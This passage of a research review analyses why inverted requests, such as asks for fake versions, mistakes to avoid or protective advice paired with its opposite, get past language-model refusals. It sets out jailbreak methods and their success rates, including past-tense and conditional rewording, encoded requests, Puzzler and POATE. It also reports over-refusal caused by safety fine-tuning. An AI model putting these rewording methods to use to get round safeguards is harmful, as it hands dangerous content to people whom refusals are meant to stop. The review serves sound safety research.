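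The questions may explain some of this difference. "Not a gas" has natural counterparts in "solid" and "liquid", so a model can learn a meaning for the whole phrase. "Not the capital of Spain" could be any of a very long list of other cities, and a model can reasonably choose a stock favourite. The models differed too. Yoon and colleagues studied assistants and got their clearest results from Gemma, while Zhejian Zhou and colleagues studied models that had not been trained as assistants and examined Llama and Mistral in most detail. Nobody has yet run both sets of tests on the same models and questions.

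On either account, a model can register a negation internally and still give the answer that the negation rules out.

### Different ways to express a negation

Models can be much less accurate when a question is negated with "not" than with a negative prefix. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on yes-or-no questions about what follows from statements such as "Savir is probably going to be at the party". Some questions began "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it invalid to conclude that", and others used "not correct" or "not valid" instead. The two versions were logically equivalent, but average accuracy was 52.3% with the prefix and 33.6% with "not". Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 fell by nearly as much.

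Sonnet scored 17.5% on yes-or-no questions, far below chance, so it must have been reading the "not" questions in a consistent way that the researchers counted as wrong. Hasan and colleagues suggest that Sonnet may have understood them as most people would. In conversation, people usually ask "Is it not correct that Savir might come?" to seek agreement, and the natural reply is "yes". The researchers also turned reasoning off wherever they could, so the models had little chance to work out the logic before answering.

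This matters for inverted requests because many don't contain the word "not". A fake-version request uses a word such as "false" or "wrong", which works more like "incorrect" than like "not correct". Zhejian Zhou and colleagues studied only explicit markers such as "not" and left out words like "unhappy" and "seldom". Error rates for "not" may therefore overstate how often models miss the negation in fake-version requests.

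### Moral judgements under "should" and "should not"

Two audits from January 2026 seemed to show negation failures with more serious consequences. Elkins and Chun (2026), *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, tested 16 models on 14 moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability, and he could easily rob a store. The models had to agree or disagree with a proposal such as "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store". Elkins and Chun counted a model as endorsing the robbery if it agreed with the first or disagreed with the second.

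By this count, four small open models endorsed the proposed actions 24% of the time under "should" and 77% under "should not". A more complicated wording, "He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store", raised the figure to 100%. Both audits have since been revised, and the result in the revised version of this one is much weaker. Two trained annotators read and coded 198 of the answers, and the final column shows the share of genuine endorsements that Elkins and Chun estimate from the annotators' coding.

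| Wording | Small open models | US commercial models | Chinese commercial models | Human-coded estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "should" | 24% | 25% | 37% | 34% |
| "should not" | 77% | 34% | 21% | 26% |
| "should not … if it means" | 100% | 57% | 44% | 42% |

The simple count treated 102 answers in the sample as endorsements, but 39 of them were not. In 25 of those 39, the model's written reasoning opposed the action. In the human-coded figures, models endorsed the actions slightly less often under "should not" than under "should", so the jump under simple negation disappears. The sample is small, so a difference of a few points means little. Elkins and Chun now present the agree-or-disagree figures as upper limits, but others, including Hasan and colleagues, have cited the 77% and 100% without that qualification.

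The small models disagreed with "should" about 76% of the time and with "should not" about 77% of the time, as if the "not" made no difference. They may have missed the word, or they may have tended to disagree with whatever they read. The second is a serious possibility because Hasan and colleagues found that most of their models leaned towards "yes" or "no" regardless of the logic. The models also had to give their decision before any reasoning, and in nearly a third of the small models' answers that the annotators read, the reasoning contradicted the decision.

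The companion audit, *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), covers 23 models and 39,975 decisions on 14 dilemmas. In its April 2026 version, small open models endorse the actions 29% of the time under "should", 80% under "should not" and 97% under the complicated wording. These figures also come from counting agree-or-disagree answers without human coding, so they probably overstate endorsement.

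Elkins and Chun also measured the largest gap in endorsement between any two wordings of a dilemma, which averaged 52 percentage points across the models. For Grok 4.1, the gap was 48 points without reasoning and 23 with it. Reasoning helped other model families less, and on some dilemmas it made the answers less consistent.

### What would link negation errors to jailbreaks

None of these studies tests jailbreaks. The questions about capitals and amphibians are harmless and can be answered in a few words. Elkins and Chun note that they measured opinions about dilemmas, not compliance with instructions.

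If a model missed the negation completely, it would treat a request for a fake harmful procedure as a request for the real one, and its safety training should make it refuse. For negation errors to explain a successful jailbreak, the model has to take the word "fake" into account when it decides whether to refuse, but not when it writes the answer. The work on internal mechanisms makes this plausible, since it shows models responding to a negation internally and still giving the original answer. But neither team studied refusals, so we don't know whether a model's decision to refuse draws on the same internal signal.

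Even if the split occurs, it would explain only some inverted requests. A model that lists piracy sites when someone asks which ones to avoid has processed the negation correctly, and so has a model that answers an opposite-task request with the contrast the user asked for. Fake-version requests are the only form where losing the negation would itself turn a harmless answer into a harmful one.

An experiment on this link would need to measure both things in the same models. Researchers could train a model to withhold something harmless, such as the bakery's bread recipe, so that they had an exact answer key and no dangerous text to handle. They would ask for the recipe directly, to confirm that the model refuses, and then ask for a fake one. For each answer, they would record whether the model refused and which steps of the real recipe it gave. They would also use the same wording to ask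 for false versions of recipes the model is free to share, to see how often it ignores the negation when it has no reason to refuse.

A correlation between the two error rates would be weak evidence that lost negations cause the leaks, because weaker models may be worse at both negation and refusal. The researchers would also have to change how well one copy of the model handles negation, for example by adapting Yoon and colleagues' training to requests for false answers. They would give a second copy the same amount of unrelated training and check that neither copy had become more likely to refuse. If lost negations cause the leaks, the first copy should reveal less of the real recipe. If it still gives nineteen correct steps and one deliberate mistake, it has understood the request, and better handling of negation won't stop the leak.

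## Second explanation: safety training learned how harmful requests are usually worded

The first explanation covers what a model writes when it answers, but not why it answers a request for a fake bomb recipe, which mentions a bomb as plainly as a request for a real one. The second explanation is that developers teach refusal through examples, and most of these ask directly for something harmful. A model that has learned to associate refusal with direct requests may answer an inverted one, even if it interprets the request correctly.

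### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two ways in which safety training fails, and later researchers have widely adopted them.

Competing objectives arise because developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a request can make these aims conflict. In one attack, Wei and colleagues told the model to open its answer with a cheerful agreement. Training penalises models for refusing harmless instructions like this one. Once the model has written the agreement, a refusal is an unlikely continuation, so the model tends to answer. GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 22% of 32 harmful requests under this attack. When the team replaced the agreement with "Hello!", the figure fell to 6%.

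Mismatched generalization arises because a model's initial training covers far more kinds of text than its safety training. Wei and colleagues' main example is Base64, a code that turns text into letters and digits. GPT-4 had learned to read Base64, but its safety training probably included no requests written that way. It answered 34% of the harmful requests when both the request and the answer were in Base64.

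Both failures could apply to inverted requests. A request for common mistakes is usually harmless, so there is good reason to comply. With an opposite-task request, the model may have written a page of sound protective advice before it reaches the comparison, and stopping there would be abrupt. The innocent background stories that Zhou and colleagues added to their attack also create competing objectives, since *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) gives claims of an educational or research purpose as typical examples. Mismatched generalization could occur because safety training may have included few requests for lists of typical errors on dangerous topics. The model can still write such lists because its training data includes many textbooks that contain them.

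The two accounts differ on whether more training data would help. Wei and colleagues argue that competing objectives come from what developers train a model to do, so more data won't remove the conflict. If the problem is mismatched generalization, adding examples of the missing wording to safety training should fix it. Neither account explains why a supposedly fake answer would contain the truth.

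### The past-tense experiment

The clearest controlled test of mismatched generalization changes the tense of harmful requests. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) took 100 harmful requests from the public benchmark JailbreakBench and had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword them as questions about the past. The same change would turn "Tell me how to make the bakery's bread" into "How did the bakery make its bread?" They tried up to 20 rewordings of each request and counted a success if GPT-4 judged any of the answers harmful. They then repeated the experiment with the future tense.

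| Model | Direct request | Past tense, 20 attempts | Future tense, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |

The 88% for GPT-4o depends a good deal on allowing 20 attempts per request. A single rewording worked 57% of the time, which is the fairer figure to compare with 1%. Twelve of the 100 requests failed all 20 times, so some requests must have been much harder to get answered than others.

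Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly labeled 1% of harmless answers as harmful would record a false success for about 18% of requests after 20 attempts. GPT-4o's success rate was 65% under a second judge, Llama-3 70B, which was instructed to require specific details. Neither problem plausibly explains a rise from 1% to 57% on the first attempt.

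It's less clear that the models were reacting only to the form of the request. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that safety training may include more harmful requests about the future, or that models may treat questions about the past as less harmful. The second possibility involves meaning as well as wording, because many questions about the past are genuine history questions. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, gave harmful answers to 78% of the past-tense requests. Its errors look more like poor judgement than a failure to notice possible harm. In summaries of its reasoning, it often acknowledged that a request might be harmful, but then treated it as historical and answered, usually in less detail than other models.

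*A Simple Adaptive Past-Tense Attack for Jailbreaking Multimodal* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) extended the method to image generators under the name PAST2HARM. It reported success rates of 83% for Google's Nano Banana Pro, 67% for OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and 100% for Stable Diffusion XL, an open model with weaker filters. The future tense again did worse. However, PAST2HARM strengthens the historical framing after a refusal and escalates to worse content after an acceptance, so these rates don't isolate the effect of tense. In another comparison in the paper, the average success rate was 33.8% without this adaptation and 62.3% with it, both lower than the three rates above. One possible explanation for the attack's success, Mukhopadhyay suggests, is that safety training consists mostly of present-tense requests.

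The past-tense results show that a small change in wording can get past a refusal. That makes the same explanation plausible for inverted requests but doesn't establish it, because inverting a request also changes what the person claims to want. Someone who asks how the bakery made its bread is still asking for the recipe, while someone who asks for a fake recipe claims to want something else.

### Commands, questions and conditionals

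Andriushchenko and Flammarion's rewording also turned commands into questions. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) separated this change from the change of tense. They started with the same 100 requests, all phrased as commands, and had a language model rewrite each in seven other grammatical forms, including statements, conditional sentences and questions in different tenses. They tested 16 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, giving each ten tries per request.

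Conditionals were the most effective form for all 16 models, raising the success rate by 15 to 71 percentage points over commands. In a smaller model, Gemma-2 2B, which answered each request once, no commands succeeded, but 11 present-tense questions, 17 past-tense questions and 24 conditionals did. For that model, most of the past-tense effect came from phrasing the request as a question, not from the tense.

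The team then examined the post-training data of three open model families. Depending on the family and the stage of training, between 59% and 87% of user prompts ended in a command rather than a question. These figures cover both harmless and harmful prompts, so they don't directly show how the harmful ones were worded.

### Noticing harm without refusing

A model might answer a reworded harmful request because it doesn't detect the harm, or because it detects the harm but doesn't refuse. To find out which, Klerings and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier based on a model's internal state, to distinguish harmful commands from harmless ones on similar topics. The probe was right about 70% of the time on new commands and about as often on the other seven forms of request. The models therefore seemed to detect harm about equally well however the request was phrased, although 70%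 is a modest score when guessing would give 50%.

Klerings and colleagues also found a feature inside Gemma-2 2B that was more active when the model read commands. When they strengthened it, the model refused all 97 harmful requests that it had previously answered when they weren't worded as commands. When they weakened it, the model stopped refusing 23 of 100 commands it had previously refused, but only 8 of the resulting answers were harmful. They concluded that refusal depends partly on harm and partly on grammatical form.

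The 97 out of 97 result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the team chose the feature from a list of those with the most influence on refusal, then set its strength high enough to push the model's refusal signal past its usual threshold. Random features at the same strength produced refusals only 18% of the time, but the team hadn't selected those for their influence on refusal. A better comparison would use a feature that influenced refusal just as strongly but was unrelated to grammar.

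In *ASGUARD*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) reached a similar conclusion about the past tense. They identified attention heads in four open models that seemed to help the attack succeed, and switching them off lowered its success rate by 4 to 13 percentage points. They argue that these heads mark a request as historical, which stops the model from refusing even though it has detected the harm. The small drops suggest that other parts of the model also contribute to the attack's success.

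Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, draw a related distinction between "refusal failure", where a model gives a harmful answer to a request in ordinary language, and "semantic evasion", where the request keeps its meaning but is written in an unfamiliar code. To study semantic evasion, they taught models codes that replace letters with other letters. After learning such a code from harmless text only, Llama-3-8B kept almost all of its maths ability in the code but lost much of its tendency to refuse. It solved 64.3% of school maths problems in code, compared with 67.0% in plain English, and gave harmful answers to 40.3% of coded harmful requests, compared with 1.7% of plain ones.

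Commercial models showed the same pattern. Gemini 3 Flash learned the code from examples in its prompt, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 2.3% for plain requests to 43.0% for coded ones. The rate for GPT-4.1 mini rose from 13.3% to 74.3%, but that result is harder to interpret because its training had included some harmful coded examples. Li and colleagues didn't establish whether the models recognised the harm in the coded requests. Klerings and colleagues' results are the closer comparison for inverted requests, which are in ordinary language and so would count as refusal failures.

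### Adding the missing examples

If gaps in safety training cause the problem, filling them should help. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo (training the finished model further on a small set of examples). They used 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested the model on the other 50 requests. To keep the model from refusing everything, they mixed in about 900 to 19,000 ordinary conversations.

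| Share of refusals in the training mix | Past-tense attack success, 20 attempts | Refusals of borderline harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

A few hundred examples were enough to stop the attack almost completely, as mismatched generalization would predict. The mix with 2% refusals looks like the best compromise, although nearly a quarter of the requests still succeeded. The harmless requests in the last column were about the same topics as the harmful ones but weren't in the past tense, so we don't know how often the fine-tuned models refused ordinary history questions, where we would expect the most over-refusal.

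The remedy worked less well when Park and colleagues tried it on four open models. With 5% refusals in the mix, the attack's success rate on Qwen2.5-7B fell only from 51% to 47%. With 30%, it fell to zero, but the model also refused 98.5% of a set of difficult harmless requests, up from 12.9%. On Gemma-2-9B, 5% was enough to stop the attack, but the model's score on a general-knowledge test dropped from 72.2% to 43.1%.

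*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) suggests that such training makes models refuse harmless requests because the models learn to associate refusal with innocent phrases that happen to appear in the harmful examples. One harmless request containing such a phrase asked how to legally retrieve documents from an office filing cabinet. Models refused such requests less often as the researchers reworded them to be less like the harmful originals.

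Fine-tuning a finished model shows that extra examples can repair the weakness, but not that a lack of them caused it. Klerings and colleagues tested the cause more directly by training three copies of a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had not yet had any safety training. They gave one copy no safety examples, another only harmful commands with refusals, and the third harmful requests in a mixture of grammatical forms. The table shows how often an attack succeeded at least once in ten tries.

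| Form of the test request | No safety examples | Commands only | Mixed forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Statement | 27% | 5% | 7% |
| Present-tense question | 69% | 38% | 10% |
| Past-tense question | 86% | 58% | 10% |
| Conditional | 90% | 85% | 8% |

This experiment is the best evidence for the second explanation. The copies of the model differed only in their safety examples, and the one trained on commands refused every harmful command but answered most of the conditional requests. Training on mixed forms fixed that without lowering scores on general tests, but it made the model worse at refusing commands, probably because its safety examples included fewer of them. None of the eight forms was an inverted request.

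### Evidence that content matters too

Wording alone can't explain which requests models refuse. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested a persuasion technique in which someone asks for too much, gets turned down and then asks for less. The smaller requests asked for a critical opinion about a type of institution. Anthropic's Opus 5 answered them 29.3% of the time when asked directly and 65.8% of the time after refusing a larger version. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. The smaller request was worded identically in both conditions, so the earlier conversation must also have affected the models' responses.

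Another part of the study is more relevant to inverted requests. Jordan took 265 cases in which a model had sometimes refused to produce something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send. A language model rewrote each request to ask for an explanation of the same topic instead. The models answered 263 of the rewritten requests on all four tries. Based on how often the models had refused the originals, Jordan calculated that they would have answered only about 29 on all four tries if the rewriting had made no difference.

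This suggests that refusals depend on what the answer would provide. But the rewriting changed the wording as well as the content, and Jordan had no comparison group of requests that asked for the same usable material in different words. That comparison matters because Klerings and colleagues found that a change of grammar alone can remove many refusals. Jordan also left out the clearly harmful requests and kept only those that a model had both answered and refused on repeated tries. A small change might have been enough to tip such borderline cases, so the same rewriting may not work on requests that models consistently refuse.

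Even if refusal depends on content, inverted requests could still succeed because they misdescribe that content. A request for what not to do, for example, appears to be for an explanation rather than instructions, so a model that bases refusal on a request's stated purpose could accept it. Yuan and colleagues similarly criticize refusal training as brittle because it focuses on the intent that a prompt implies.

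### Whether one fix protects against other attacks

Training against one kind of request often gives little protection against others. Wei and colleagues found that every role-play attack they tried failed against Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role play. The model refused even a harmless question when it came with one of these attacks. Yet for each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one attack of another kind succeeded. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the past-tense attack succeeded on 98% of requests to R2D2, an open model trained to resist attacks that add strings of odd characters to a request.

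Some protection carries over to other wordings. In Klerings and colleagues' experiment, training on commands alone reduced the success rate of past-tense questions from 86% to 58% and nearly eliminated harmful answers to statements, but it hardly affected conditionals. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) reported a similar gap in the other direction. Models trained to refuse harmful questions complied with harmful commands more often than models trained to refuse harmful commands did.

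Park and colleagues repaired Llama-3.1-8B's weakness to harmful requests worded in the past tense by fine-tuning the model while damping the attention heads they had identified. Success rates for two other attacks also fell, from 15% to 1% and from 30% to 15%. But the share of difficult harmless requests that were refused rose from 28.9% to 66.8%, so the model may simply have become more reluctant to answer anything.

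It's hard to predict which kinds of request refusal training will carry over to. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite earlier findings that refusals learned in English carry over to other languages. The two researchers suggest that models represent the same idea similarly across languages but differently in the past and present tenses. Klerings and colleagues' results fit this suggestion poorly, because their probes detected signs of harm inside the models about equally well in every tense.

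Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) ran the closest test to inversion in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* They found that GPT-4o would write questions to match a harmful answer, although it had been trained not to answer harmful questions. But swapping question and answer is different from asking for a false or opposite version of something.

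None of these teams trained a model to refuse one form of inverted request and then tested it on the others. The closest evidence is Llama 3's tendency to refuse to write anything false, which blocked most fake-version requests but blocked fewer when another model reworded them. If inverted requests behave like past-tense requests, training a model on a few hundred refusals of fake-version requests might stop that attack but do little against requests for mistakes to avoid. Developers would also have to include many harmless requests for wrong answers and common errors, with full answers, or the model might start refusing those too.

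## Third explanation: a request and its opposite draw on the same knowledge

According to the third explanation, a model interprets an inverted request correctly and does what the user wants. The answer contains something harmful because preventing a thing takes much the same knowledge as causing it. For example, bakers are advised to keep the oven door shut for the first twenty minutes because opening it too early can make a sponge cake sink. Someone who wanted to ruin the cake could use the same advice by doing the opposite. A warning about a scam is of little use unless it describes the scam, and a programmer can't repair a security flaw without knowing where it is.

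If this explanation is right, better comprehension may make the leaks worse. A model that reads a negation correctly can clearly set out both what to do and what not to do, without the garbling that a misreading may cause.

This explanation accounts for what the answer contains but not for why the model answers. A model could identify the half of a request that asks for something harmful and refuse that half. Explaining why it often doesn't requires the second explanation or the competing objectives that Wei and colleagues describe.

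"The same knowledge" can also mean two things. Sometimes the protective answer already contains the harmful one, so the asker needs nothing more. In other cases the model only draws on the same knowledge to write either answer, and the asker still has to get it to write the harmful one.

### How much a wrong answer gives away

The arithmetic here is this report's own analysis and does not come from a study of jailbreaks. Suppose an oven has ten settings, exactly one of them is right for a certain loaf, and the reader has no idea which. Information theory measures what the reader learns in bits, where one bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities. Finding the right setting among ten takes log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. If someone truthfully names *k* wrong settings out of *N*, the reader learns

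log₂(*N* / (*N* − *k*)) bits.

If there are only two settings, naming the wrong one identifies the right one, which takes log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If there are ten, naming one wrong setting gives log₂(10/9) ≈ 0.15 bits, less than a twentieth of the 3.32 bits needed to identify the right one.

| What the reader learns about the ten settings | Settings still possible | Information gained |
|---|---|---|
| One is wrong | 9 | 0.15 bits |
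| Five are wrong | 5 | 1.00 bit |
| Nine are wrong | 1 | 3.32 bits |
| Setting 5 is too cool | 5 | 1.00 bit |
| Setting 5 is too cool and setting 7 is too hot | 1 | 3.32 bits |

Each mistake added to a list therefore reveals much more as the list nears completion. The first five mistakes together give one bit, as much as the ninth gives by itself. Two mistakes without reasons give 0.32 bits, but two with the right reasons can give the whole answer.

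*Learning from Complementary Labels* (2017) addresses a similar problem in machine learning, that of training a program to classify things when each example is labelled only with a category it does not belong to. With two categories, such a label is as informative as an ordinary one, but with more categories it is less informative. Feng, Kaneko and colleagues (2019), in *Learning with Multiple Complementary Labels*, let people name several wrong categories per example, because naming only one "notably limits" what the method can do. Programs trained only on these labels can still learn to pick the right category, since the little information in each label adds up over many examples.

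The formula assumes that the wrong answer could be any of the nine. A believable mistake is usually close to the truth, which makes it more revealing. If the reader knows that the model always picks a neighbouring setting, "not 5" leaves only 4 and 6 and gives 2.32 bits. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) also reports that plausible wrong answers are especially effective for training language models, and that models trained with negative examples become much better at telling correct answers from plausible wrong ones.

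It also assumes that the "wrong" answer is wrong. If a model asked for a wrong setting gives the right one 80% of the time and otherwise picks a wrong one at random, its answer carries about 2 bits, thirteen times as much as an answer that is always wrong. But this helps only an asker who knows the model behaves this way. Someone who believed the answer would usually rule out the correct setting.

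The differences become larger with longer procedures. A recipe with twenty steps, each with ten possible settings, takes 66.4 bits to specify in full. A list that gives one wrong setting for each step, without explanation, provides 3.0 bits. A convincing fake, with one deliberate error in an unknown place, leaves the reader unsure which of the twenty steps is wrong and which of nine other settings belongs there. That is log₂(20 × 9) = 7.5 bits of uncertainty, so the fake provides 58.9 of the 66.4 bits, nearly twenty times as much as the list of mistakes.

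Bits measure how far an answer narrows the possibilities, not how dangerous it is. The number of bits also depends on what the reader already knows. A list of common errors might give an expert the one missing step but not help a beginner.

### Lists of mistakes and counterexamples

This arithmetic suggests that a what-not-to-do request reveals little if the answer gives only a few mistakes from many possibilities, without reasons. "Don't bake it at setting 2" is nearly useless to someone who wants the recipe, and so is advice that would fit any task, such as "don't rush". The risk grows when there are few options, when the list is nearly complete, or when each mistake comes with its reason or correction. Good teaching materials usually include reasons and corrections, because a pupil learns little from hearing only that an answer is wrong. A model trained to be helpful will tend to add them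 too, even if the user didn't ask.

The arithmetic doesn't apply when the mistakes are what the asker wants. In the piracy case Telangana Today reported, the sites to avoid were exactly the ones ChatGPT had just refused to name. The word "avoid" changed what the user was supposed to do with the list but not what was on it, so the user had nothing left to work out.

Counterexamples differ in the same way, depending on the claim they refute. A counterexample to "nothing can do this" is something that can, so it gives the asker a working instance. For example, soda bread, which rises without yeast, refutes "every loaf needs yeast" and gives anyone who wants a yeast-free recipe a starting point. A counterexample to "everything can do this" only removes one option. A flour that makes a bad loaf refutes "every flour makes a good loaf", but knowing about it is little help in choosing which flour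 to use.

Evidence on how often what-not-to-do requests succeed is poor. Ogundoyin and colleagues report that their reverse-psychology attack worked on custom GPTs 53.14% of the time on average, with the highest rates for those meant for writing (59.57%), productivity (56.57%) and education (53.78%). However, they define the attack as asking for restricted content "negatively or indirectly", which covers much more than asking for lists of things to avoid. The piracy case is a single exchange that one user shared in screenshots. In *Cheating ChatGPT 3.5*, a user on OpenAI's community forum discussed a similar exchange with ChatGPT 3.5 and found that version 4.0 did not list the sites when given the same requests.

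### Working out an aim from its precautions

Two teams have built attacks that depend on a model's ability to connect a harm with its prevention. *Play Guessing Game with LLM* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes one called Puzzler. It starts from advice on preventing a harmful act, turns that advice into clues about how someone might get round the precautions, and leaves the target model to infer the aim. Similarly, most people told that a baker keeps opening the oven door, uses stale baking powder and overfills the tin could guess that the baker wants the cake to fail.

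Chang and colleagues tested Puzzler on 50 requests from AdvBench and on MaliciousInstructions, a set of 100 harmful instructions that GPT-3 wrote. Puzzler succeeded an average of 96.6% of the time on four commercial models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro), but only 17% of the time on two versions of Meta's Llama 2. Three of the researchers judged the answers by a lenient standard, counting any potentially negative, immoral or illegal content as a success.

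The same three people also checked whether each successful answer matched the original request, which the model had never seen. On the commercial models, between 86% and 90% did. This second measure is a better test of whether the models had understood, because a model that only reacted to the surface of the clues would be unlikely to arrive at the right aim so often.

The Llama 2 models reacted to sensitive words instead, so they refused most requests for purely protective advice. Chang and colleagues recorded how often each model answered the preliminary questions, which asked only for ways to prevent harm. The commercial models answered 98.5% of them, while the larger Llama 2 model answered 46.7% and the smaller one 20%. Refusing so often made the Llama 2 models hard to attack, but also much less useful to anyone who wanted to protect themselves.

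Puzzler's success can't be credited to inversion alone, because the attack also places the clues in a stock role-play scene. Other role-play prompts did badly on the newer models, succeeding 2% and 13% of the time on GPT-4 and never on GPT-4 Turbo, which suggests that role play alone was not enough. But the team did not test the original requests in the same scene without the clues, which is the only comparison that would separate the two effects.

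Puzzler also did much worse when Sachdeva and colleagues tried it. It succeeded on 52% of requests to GPT-4o and 0% to 21% of requests to each of four smaller open models. The team used different models and a stricter test of success, so the results don't contradict Chang and colleagues' figures, but they suggest that 96.6% is far from typical.

### Asking for protection and a contrast

Sachdeva and colleagues' attack, POATE, pairs a protective request with a request for a contrast. They drew 50 harmful requests from each of the benchmarks AdvBench, MaliciousInstructions and XSTest, the last of which also includes harmless requests that look harmful. A separate language model wrote inverted versions of all 150, and the team sent these to five models. For comparison, they also tried several older attacks, including the Fallacy Failure Attack, which asks for a fake version.

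| Model | POATE | Fallacy Failure Attack | Puzzler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 37% | 0% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 51% | 23% | 21% |
| Phi-3-mini | 58% | 0% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 73% | 73% | 52% |

These are averages over the three benchmarks. POATE averaged about 57% overall. It did best on MaliciousInstructions (64%) and AdvBench (60%) and worst on XSTest (47%).

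If fake-version and opposite-task requests exploited the same weakness, models that resist one should also resist the other. GPT-4o was equally vulnerable to both, but Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3-mini complied with POATE most of the time and never with the Fallacy Failure Attack. The comparison slightly favours POATE, which got a second attempt after a refusal, while the fake-version requests used only one of the three background stories that Zhou and colleagues had tried. That probably doesn't explain a difference of 67 points. Some models may refuse because of the word "fake", as Llama 3 did in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, and opposite-task requests don't contain that word.

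POATE's success also varied by type of harm.

| Type of harm | Requests | Average success over five models |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 55 | 72% |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 10 | 66% |
| Other (malware and privacy) | 2 | 60% |
| Illegal activity | 56 | 59% |
| Physical harm | 27 | 21% |

The third explanation would predict the high success rate for fraud, since advice on avoiding fraud has to describe how frauds work. The success rate for hate was nearly as high, which is harder to explain this way because an argument against a prejudice doesn't need to include a good argument for it. The hate category had only ten requests, though, so its rate is weak evidence.

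The low figure for physical harm is partly due to how the team produced the requests. The language model that inverted them often replaced a specific violent act with something vague, such as preventing harm in general, and the contrast to a vague request is also vague. This happened with 22% of the XSTest requests, mainly those about physical harm, compared with 6% for AdvBench and 2% for MaliciousInstructions. That makes 15 requests in all. Even if all of them concerned physical harm and none ever succeeded, the success rate on the other 12 requests in the category would be only 48%, well below the rate for fraud. So models may also be better at refusing requests about physical harm, perhaps because developers train them harder on it.

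### Whether the models understood, and whether POATE hid anything

In POATE, the first attempt names the harmful act in the part of the prompt that asks for a contrast. A second attempt, made only if the model refuses, leaves the act unnamed. About 79% of the successes came from the first version, in which models described the named act even though the same models almost always refused direct requests. Concealed intent therefore can't be the whole explanation, although Sachdeva and colleagues present POATE as a way to get past safeguards without openly revealing a harmful purpose.

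The first version alone had a success rate of roughly 45% (79% of 57%). That is close to the 44% or so in the paper's abstract, which the paper doesn't otherwise explain. The 79% doesn't show that naming the act works better, because the second version was tried only on requests where the first had failed.

The second version is better evidence that models understand the inversion. It asks for protective advice and an unspecified opposite, so the model has to work out what the opposite is, which it could hardly do without understanding how the two halves are related. On AdvBench, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 23 of the 50 requests in the first version and to another 13 of the remaining 27 in the second.

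Other results from the same experiments support this explanation. Within the same model family, the attacks succeeded more often on larger models. Telling models to work out a request's intent before answering blocked most of the attacks, which suggests that the models could recognise that intent. Sachdeva and colleagues also added a string of odd characters, found by a computer search, of the kind that had broken the safeguards of older models. On Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced POATE's average success rate from 67% to 25%. They suggest that newer models have learned to recognise such strings. The string may also have made the request harder to understand, which would weaken an attack that depends on the model understanding it.

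POATE is weaker evidence that a protective answer already contains the harmful one. GPT-4 rated GPT-4o's full answers for harm on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was about 1.5. The researchers thought this was far too low, so they extracted the harmful parts of 30 answers by hand and had them rated separately. Those parts averaged about 4. The researchers could separate them only because the request asked for a contrast, which led the model to put the harmful material in its own part of the answer. The model may have drawn on the same knowledge for both parts, but the protective part didn't contain the harmful material.

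A simple control would show how much harmful information protective advice reveals by itself. Researchers could send only the protective half of each request and have an expert check the answers for anything that would help someone do harm. If the answers contained little, refusing to provide the contrast would be enough to stop the attack, and legitimate users would lose almost nothing. If they contained a lot, a model could be safe only by giving worse advice to people trying to protect themselves. Sachdeva and colleagues do not report this comparison. If the information argument is right, the result would vary by subject, with detailed warnings about scams revealing more than general advice on preventing violence.

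### The Waluigi effect

A more speculative hypothesis is that training a model to behave well makes the opposite behaviour easier to bring out. Cleo Nardo proposed this in a 2023 essay on the forum LessWrong, *The Waluigi Effect mega post*, and named the effect after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's games. If the idea were correct, safety training would itself help inverted requests succeed.

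Nardo gives several reasons. Rules and violations of them tend to occur together in the text that models learn from, so stating a rule makes a violation more likely to follow. Stories with a hero usually have a villain with the opposite traits. Nardo also makes an argument about information, much like the one about oven settings. Describing a polite, honest and law-abiding character takes a lot of information, most of it to pick out the relevant traits. Given that description, a model needs very little more to produce the opposite character, because it only has to reverse each trait.

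Nardo also conjectured that a chatbot would eventually slip into the bad character and stay there, since a villain can pretend to be good but a good character would not act like a villain. Commenters on the essay showed that this doesn't follow. Suppose the good character always writes "A", the bad one writes "A" or "B" with equal probability, and both are equally likely at the start. Each "A" is then evidence for the good character. After *n* of them, the probability of the bad character is

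1 / (2<sup>*n*</sup> + 1),

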